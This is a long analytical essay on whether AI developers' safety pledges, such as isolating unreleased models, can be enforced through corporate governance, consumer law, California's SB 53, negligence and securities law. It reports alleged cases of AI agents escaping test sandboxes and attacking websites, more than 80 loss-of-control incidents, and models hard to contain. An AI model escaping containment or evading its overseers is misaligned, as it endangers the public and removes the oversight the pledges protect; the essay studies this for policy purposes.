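In September a single resignation had more visible effects than either letter. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, and Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who stayed, publicly agreed with him. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) describes a broader response from lawmakers than earlier warnings had drawn. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the developers' slowdown pledges, OpenAI's training pause and the White House accord all followed within the month. The resignation was not the only cause, because the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed many people, including Coxon. He publicly called the companies' known behaviour dangerous, which a confidentiality agreement could not easily have prevented, but he did not reveal a broken pledge.

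*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, some of whom said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Several employees thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost.

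That two dozen people talked to one reporter suggests that *q* is well above zero for general worries, at least when the speaker can stay anonymous. It is weaker evidence about specific breaches, because a report that Company A moved a certain model on a certain night might narrow the source to one of five people, while many people could have voiced a general fear about containment. Mills also describes a debate among staff over whether to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only inside the companies. The public would then never see those models, and would depend even more on the people who work with them to learn whether a company had kept a promise to contain them.

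## Can boards, trusts and charters bind the people who run the company?

Company A's managers can replace an engineer who refuses to move a model to an ordinary cluster, but replacing a director is harder. Some developers have deliberately given outsiders power over their own executives as a way to bind themselves. A promise can outlast the chief executive's change of mind if he needs someone else's consent to withdraw it.

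The philosopher Jon Elster used Odysseus as his model for arrangements in which people bind themselves in advance. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he plugged the crew's ears with wax so that they would not be tempted either. A director who owns a lot of shares, or who owes her seat to the chief executive, has no similar protection from the pressures that could lead the company to break its commitments.

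Suppose Company A has pledged to isolate its unreleased models, and its managers want to stop doing so. Whether anyone can hold them to the pledge depends on who is allowed to amend it, who would learn of a breach, who could stop a model from running, and who could remove that person. A safety officer's veto offers little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the officer.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

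Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who drafted the design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, at first one out of five and later a majority. They may ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it can withhold some, such as customers' confidential data.

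Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the draft share prospectus filed on 26 October, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Since February, the trustees have had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, but a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of that vote. If most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public's votes, and it lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Ordinary investors therefore can't force Anthropic to keep a costly pledge or to abandon one.

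The trust's directors have only a four-to-three majority, so the three directors whom the founders elect need just one more vote to drop a pledge. Suppose each of the trust's four directors has a 20% chance of giving way and they decide independently. The chance that at least one gives way is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

In October the trust didn't have even that majority. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, and that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. If the board had split three to three, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The board may never split this way, but the trustees could have ruled that out by filling the seat.

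The trustees have less say over pledges than over directors. The board only has to consult them before it changes the safety policy, so in February it could drop the pledge to pause whatever they advised. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can block important decisions. Both may be right, because the company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trust could then act through its directors.

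It is less clear who would stop a dangerous model. The two directors on the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor, had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on whether to release such a model. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the five trustees in Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026).

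In October the trust had four trustees: a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees like these may be well able to spot an executive who is misleading them, but less able to judge whether a system with a filtered internet connection still counts as "isolated". Reinterpretations of a pledge depend on questions like that.

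The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms, which protects them from the executives. But the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. KSL reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee.

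The trust can also be overruled. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and the majority required grew over time. Mowshowitz concludes from the new prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, Anthropic has formally given that power to the same kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Outsiders couldn't check the exact terms in early October because the trust agreement was still unpublished, according to loops.

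### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic already had. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, oversee charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object. They agreed not to, subject to conditions.

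A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business and owns 26% of it. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum with California's attorney general under which the foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

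On paper, OpenAI's arrangement goes further than Anthropic's because it names a committee that can block the release of a particular model, but the committee has to use that power. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's specific power is also over releases, whereas Company A's pledge concerns unreleased models. To enforce a pledge like that, the committee would have to use its broader power over safety procedures, and it would first have to learn that a model had moved.

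Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a 26% stake in the company, so its charitable budget grows with the value of the business it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap between the boards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote.

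### A developer inside a conventional company

Google DeepMind has no trust or foundation above it. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google's safety framework relies on councils of the company's own people. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is above those councils, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

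In February 2025 Google openly removed from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and it needed no consent from outside the company. Alphabet's directors could have insisted on keeping the pledge, and some of them may have more experience of supervising a large company than a trustee who visits a few times a year. But unlike such a trustee, the directors answer to the same shareholders as the managers who wanted the change.

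| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may amend a safety pledge | The board, after consulting the trust | Management, but the foundation's safety committee can require changes to procedures | Google's management |
| Who inside might learn of a breach | Directors and trustees, if they ask or someone tells them | The safety committee and directors, on the same condition | Internal councils and Alphabet's board |
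| Who can stop a model | Executives, and the board through them | The chief executive; the safety committee can halt a release | Google's executives |
| Who can remove the stopper | The trust for four directors, the founders for three | The foundation's board | Alphabet's board, in which two founders have the largest say |

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

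The public can't enforce this duty. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares. A wealthy campaigner could buy that many, but someone harmed by an escaped model would have no claim under this law unless they also held enough shares.

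Even a shareholder who qualifies to sue would probably lose. The law treats directors as having met the duty if they were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and made a choice that some person of sound judgment would approve. If Company A were a public benefit corporation, its directors could probably meet this test by discussing the risks for an afternoon, deciding that Company B's progress left them no choice, and voting to end the isolation.

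The duty does more for directors who want to keep a pledge, because it protects them from investors who would rather they didn't. A conventional board that gave up a year's profits for safety could defend itself too, by arguing that safety served shareholders in the long run. The directors of a public benefit corporation don't need that argument. (Investors can still sue any company over false statements, which is a separate matter.)

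OpenAI's foundation differs because it is a charity. An attorney general can enforce a charity's purposes on the public's behalf, without owning shares or showing personal harm. This power gave the two attorneys general their leverage in 2025.

### November 2023

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The staff had revolted against the dismissal with help from investors, who had no vote on it. Microsoft, the largest investor, did not have a seat on the board.

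Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, although the episode is often described as safety losing to money. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so it couldn't tell how well they worked. If she is right, the board had the power to enforce a pledge but lacked the information to do so.

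The directors also didn't publicly explain their charge that Altman had not been candid with them, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. A board that had caught its chief executive breaking a written pledge could have published the pledge and the evidence. That might have won over a good part of the staff, which would have been enough. But with a share sale approaching, the staff might have signed the same letter anyway.

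### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued in 2024 to enforce its original promises. He had put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. His main claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, were breach of charitable trust, meaning misuse of money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment.

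On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to reject both claims. It found that Musk had sued after a three-year limit had expired (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had argued that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019, according to Schrager in the Daily Journal. The jury was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict and said substantial evidence supported it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

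Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, so the verdict is poor evidence that such promises are unenforceable. The jury also never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly himself. The verdict does show how an open change can become safe from challenge, because everyone could see the new structure in 2019 and the time limit for suing was running. Courts often start that time limit later when a defendant has concealed what it did, so a hidden breach might be open to challenge for longer.

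Few pledges would give anyone grounds for a similar lawsuit. Musk could sue because he had given money to a charity for a stated purpose, and Company A has no donors. But a donor who sued in time could be a serious threat, since the trial put OpenAI's executives on the witness stand, and an expert had begun to testify that $134 billion of the company's value was traceable to Musk's donations when the jury returned its verdict.

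### When money and staff push the same way

The case for internal governance is that it slows decisions down. Managers who need consent have to write a proposal and give reasons, and a director can ask for another month. Some temptations to break a pledge pass in that time, for example when Company B's new model turns out to be weaker than feared. Stokel-Walker thinks Anthropic's structure would be very hard to change because several groups would have to agree.

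Anthropic's safety policy has been much easier to change. The company dropped the pledge to pause in February and has amended the policy four times since. Its directors may have had good reasons each time, but any restraining effect of the board's consent is hard to see from outside. The directors hear about the same competitors, revenue and worries about losing staff as the executives do, so an argument that persuades one group is likely to persuade the other.

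OpenAI's restructuring is the best example of a consent requirement that held. OpenAI's first plans would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. Investors wanted a simpler company, and a great deal of money was at stake. Aprill considers the settlement with the attorneys general stronger than those plans. The attorneys general owned no shares, and mass resignations at OpenAI could not threaten their jobs. They did have interests of their own, since California's attorney general also obtained a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

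But the attorneys general were ruling on a change that OpenAI had to bring to them, while nobody has to report a hidden breach. If Company A's board becomes stricter about amending the isolation pledge, its managers have more reason to leave the wording alone and quietly break the pledge by moving one model. The directors would need their own way of finding out, such as an auditor who reports to them instead of the chief executive, or an engineer who knows which director to call.

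## When does a broken safety pledge become an unlawful false statement?

No American law requires an AI developer to isolate its unreleased models, so Company A could have kept its models on an ordinary cluster and said nothing. It takes on much more legal risk if it keeps them there while telling people they are isolated. Similarly, a grocer may sell ordinary vegetables but may not label them organic. Several laws apply this principle to what a company says about its own conduct, and they let government lawyers demand the company's records.

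Whether a broken pledge is an unlawful false statement depends largely on its wording. If Company A writes "we run our strongest unreleased models only in isolation", it is making a factual claim, which becomes false the day an engineer moves one of those models to an ordinary cluster. If it writes "we will run them in isolation", it is making a promise, and under the ordinary law of fraud a broken promise is a lie only if the company never meant to keep it. If it writes that it is "deeply committed to responsible development", courts don't treat that as a false statement. Lawyers call it puffery, meaning praise too vague to disprove or rely on.

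### The precedent of privacy policies

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning important enough to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anybody lost money.

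In the late 1990s the FTC began applying this test to promises that customers couldn't check. The United States had no general law on what websites could do with people's data, but many sites had posted privacy policies, and the FTC treated breaking one as deception. In 2002 it brought a case against Microsoft over security claims for its Passport sign-in service, although nobody had found a break-in.

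The case most like Company A's is Uber's. In 2014, after press reports that its staff were looking up riders' journeys, Uber said that it closely monitored employees' access to riders' data. According to the FTC, Uber built an automated system to do this but stopped using it within a year. Passengers had no way to know that it had stopped. Uber settled in 2017 without paying a fine, but it had to accept outside audits of its privacy practices for 20 years.

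The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking the order that follows. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. So being caught once mainly means that outsiders start checking the company's promises, which nobody could do before.

Materiality is the difficulty in applying this to AI safety. A privacy policy protects the customers who rely on it, but isolating an unreleased model mostly protects other people, and share-price evidence suggests that customers care little about harm to others. The FTC presumes that an explicit claim is material, but Company A could try to show that its customers never considered isolation. Claims about the product itself are easier to challenge. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for deceptive practices and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida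 Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The Florida Attorney General accuses them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

Company B could itself sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law best known for protecting trademarks. The Act allows a business to sue a competitor that misrepresents its own "commercial activities" in advertising. If Company A won customers by advertising an isolation that didn't exist, Company B could seek damages for lost sales and demand Company A's logs as evidence. But it would have to show that the false claim mattered to those customers, and a court would want some grounds for suspicion before giving it access to the logs.

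### What Nike said about its factories

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court considered whether a company can be liable for what it says in a public argument about its ethics. In the late 1990s, critics accused Nike of tolerating abuse and unsafe conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents that the workers were protected and that their pay followed local law. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under California's false advertising law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

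Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the US Constitution protects even mistaken statements. The court disagreed by four votes to three. It held that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations, to an audience that included its customers, in order to sell its products. The majority also thought that Nike could easily check whether the claims were true. This reasoning fits safety pledges that outsiders can't verify, since often only the company can check them.

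The court didn't decide whether Nike's statements were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it in 2003 without a ruling, and Nike settled by giving $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. In 2004 California's voters narrowed the Unfair Competition Law, so a private person can now sue only after losing money or property, which Kasky had not claimed. The state's attorney general can still sue without showing such a loss.

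### California's SB 53

Consumer law applies to promises that a company chooses to make. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to make certain promises. SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates.

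These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer secures the weights of unreleased models and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. Company A's pledge would belong in this framework. But legislators left the strength of the safeguards to the companies, so Company A could write a lax framework and follow it fully. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims.

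If Company A's framework promises isolation and an engineer moves a model to an ordinary cluster, the company has failed to comply with its framework. If it then says that it is following the framework, it has also broken the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If the chief executive honestly believed that the engineers had isolated the model, the statement might be lawful, but the company would still have broken the law by not following its framework.

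The ban also covers statements outside the framework, such as a blog post about how the company manages catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover every safety claim, because a risk must pass the law's high threshold to count as catastrophic. The law doesn't define "materially". In consumer law, a statement is material if it matters to a buyer, but the people SB 53 protects often aren't buyers, so a judge would have to decide whose decisions count.

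Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty for a violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists provisions that legislators removed to meet opponents' objections, including a maximum penalty of $10 million and a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The good-faith exception was a late addition.

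They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally. Instead, developers confidentially send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Company A would therefore have to report the risks of its unreleased models to someone outside the company, but it would write the report itself. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years, so a later investigation could find it.

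California has since begun to create the auditors that SB 53 lacks. Two laws signed in September 2026 set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and require the state to register AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and follows the same plan as SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's blog, describes the sequence of state laws as a ratchet.

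The European Union's AI Act is different because it requires safety measures as well as honesty about them. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose, and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories write a safety framework, follow it and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. Companies that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

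Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

But the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Company A's pledge is about its strongest unreleased models, and the company would have a good argument that these fall outside the Act for as long as it keeps them to itself. SB 53 is weaker in most respects, but it explicitly covers internal use.

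### Two allegations against OpenAI

Nobody outside government can sue under SB 53's rules on frameworks, but anyone can read a framework and compare it with what the company publishes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has done this twice with OpenAI.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, OpenAI said the safeguards were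 needed only if high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that the model lacked this ability, although it said it had no definitive way to measure it.

This is a clear example of reinterpretation. OpenAI could have amended the framework beforehand, but it published its narrower reading on the day that reading became useful. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the original didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI may sincerely have meant the narrower version all along. The dispute shows how much the good-faith exception protects a company with a loosely worded framework, because the company can claim that it complied under a reasonable reading.

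The September allegation is harder to dispute. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal requirement. Under it, the company would assess each new model's risks in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

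OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that the framework has no category for loss of control. Even if OpenAI had assigned the tiers privately, SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model.

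The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it would enforce the state's laws but couldn't comment on possible investigations. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on other laws.

Both allegations concern published documents, or documents missing from where OpenAI had said they would be. The Midas Project couldn't have checked in the same way whether OpenAI's test environments were as secure as the company claimed.

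### California v. OpenAI

California learned more about that from the Hugging Face break-in. Rob Bonta, the attorney general who had negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring, opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company on 30 September. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office was also monitoring the rest of the AI industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

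Part of California's case against OpenAI concerns pledges that outsiders could not verify. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and test environments (sandboxes) secure enough to stop a model breaking out. He calls these statements misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that OpenAI allegedly never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for.

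Bonta's strongest evidence comes from OpenAI. The company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened, which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta also says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Disclosing only some of the incidents wasn't deceptive in itself, but it may have been if OpenAI let readers think the list was complete.

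The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta hasn't said why, but the older laws have advantages for him. The Unfair Competition Law has no good-faith exception, and a statement can violate it if it is likely to deceive the public, whether or not the risk was catastrophic. It also treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, so the state may still be able to use SB 53 indirectly.

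Public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, so it doesn't depend on what OpenAI said. Bonta argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. If a judge accepts this, careless containment could be unlawful even at a company that never promised to contain anything. California cities and counties used the same doctrine against three makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. Applying it to software tests would stretch it considerably.

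The state is seeking a court order to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, restitution, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one, the defendants would owe $400,000 in total. But courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation, and on that basis a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in 2022.

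*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it took the problem seriously and would keep working with Attorney General Bonta's office, but Bonta's complaint says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's reply may help it against the nuisance claim, because it suggests that the problem is hard for everyone. It helps less against the claim about misleading statements, because a company that knows containment is unsolved has more reason to be careful about promising it. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has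 yet ruled on them.

The FTC is looking at similar questions. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards as well as privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

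Authorities can subpoena the information that Company B lacks, but in these cases they began asking only after something had gone visibly wrong. If Company A moved a model to an ordinary cluster and nothing visibly went wrong, Company B would have no reason to complain and an attorney general would have no reason to send a subpoena, unless an employee reported the move. That is why legal protection for whistleblowers matters so much to these laws.

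### When somebody gets hurt

People harmed by an escaped model often won't have read any of the developer's statements, so they can't say that the developer deceived them. They can still sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. One of its examples is a developer whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes through a flaw in the containment and damages millions of machines.

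A pledge can help victims prove negligence. Courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If most frontier developers promise to isolate their strongest models, isolation starts to look like normal practice, and even a developer that promised nothing may have to explain why it didn't isolate its own. A pledge also makes it hard for a developer to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an escape, since it had promised to prevent one.

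A jury may also be able to consider Company A's own rules. The California Supreme Court held in 1968 that an employer's safety rules could be evidence of what reasonable care required, though not the legal standard itself. So breaking a rule wouldn't by itself prove the case, and Company A could show that it took another precaution that was just as good.

SB 53 may strengthen this argument. Van der Merwe and his colleagues note that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Since SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, a victim could argue that breaking a promise in the framework also violates the statute. Nobody has tested this in court, and a judge might decide that legislators intended it mainly to inform the public.

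Negligence law can enforce a pledge only after somebody has been hurt. The victim must also trace the harm to a particular developer, and may never find out that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and his colleagues add that cases can take years and usually settle, and that a company can't pay more than it has, however large the catastrophe.

| Law | Who can sue | Does an honest mistake excuse the company? |
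|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, on deceptive claims | The FTC | No |
| Lanham Act, on false advertising | A competitor that lost business | No |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general, other public prosecutors, people who lost money or property | No |
| SB 53, on false statements | The attorney general | Yes, if the statement was reasonable |
| SB 53, on following the framework | The attorney general | The law has no such exception |
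| Negligence | People who were harmed | Yes, if the company took reasonable care |

### How a company can stay within the law

Company A's lawyers can protect it even if it never isolates a model. They can write that the company uses "appropriate" isolation, which is close to puffery. Or they can keep a clear sentence and interpret it in the company's favor, as OpenAI may have done in February. The second approach carries some risk under consumer law, where the test is what a reasonable reader would understand, but it is safer under SB 53 because of the good-faith exception.

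A developer can also change its pledge before breaking it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework, and its reasons for the change, within 30 days of making it. Read literally, this would let Company A amend its framework on 1 March, move the model on 2 March and tell the public on 30 March. Until then, the old version would still be on its website, and a prosecutor could call that version misleading. Anthropic's policy is stricter, because the company publishes changes no later than the day they take effect.

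The public loses the safeguard even if the company publishes the revision in advance. But a company that has to announce a change before acting on it can't drop a safeguard on impulse and revise its pledge afterward.

### Will companies promise less?

If a company can be sued for breaking a promise, its safest course is not to make one. Nike's response to the Kasky ruling is evidence for this worry. It announced that it wouldn't publish its next corporate responsibility report and blamed the ruling. It resumed reporting in 2005, after the settlement and the change in the law, with a report that named the factories it used. The ruling seems to have deprived the public of a few years of information, though a company losing a lawsuit has an interest in making the ruling look harmful.

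AI developers now have a reason to keep their most ambitious promises out of their legally binding documents, because they can then revise or break those promises with less legal risk. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework as well as its older Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic keeps its California compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. Neither company has said it did this to limit its liability, and a law with its own list of required topics is an ordinary reason to write a new document. Separating the documents doesn't remove the legal risk, because SB 53's ban on false statements applies to what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

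Candour about danger can also expose a company to lawsuits. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. The plaintiffs say the warnings are right and that the companies are acting unlawfully by carrying on regardless. Whatever the merits, a cautious lawyer who reads the complaint will advise executives to talk less about catastrophe. The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property, which may be the harder part of their case.

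The worry is weaker under SB 53 than it was for Nike, because a large developer can't stay silent. It must publish a framework that covers the required topics and describes its actual approach, including for unreleased models, but it can still choose weak commitments. Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that the law requires a company to do little more than adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

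Company B might reasonably prefer a modest promise to a grand one. If Company A says only that it isolates models above a certain size, and faces a lawsuit if that is false, Company B learns something about those models, which it would not from a blog post announcing that safety comes before everything. But truthfulness laws can't make up for what the modest promise leaves out. Only a rule that sets the safeguard itself can do that, and California is moving in that direction. In November the governor's office released the next steps towards mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

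## What does securities law add once a developer sells shares to the public?

If Company A breaks its pledge to isolate its unreleased models, customers who never thought about isolation have a weak claim, but shareholders may have a better one. Investors can sue for their losses if the company sells shares while describing a safeguard that doesn't exist and the price falls when the truth comes out. Specialist law firms will bring the case for part of the money recovered.

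### Two ways to sue

The broader of the two main routes is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. It bans false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling any security. The rule can cover a blog post or an interview as well as a formal filing, if investors could be expected to pay attention to it.

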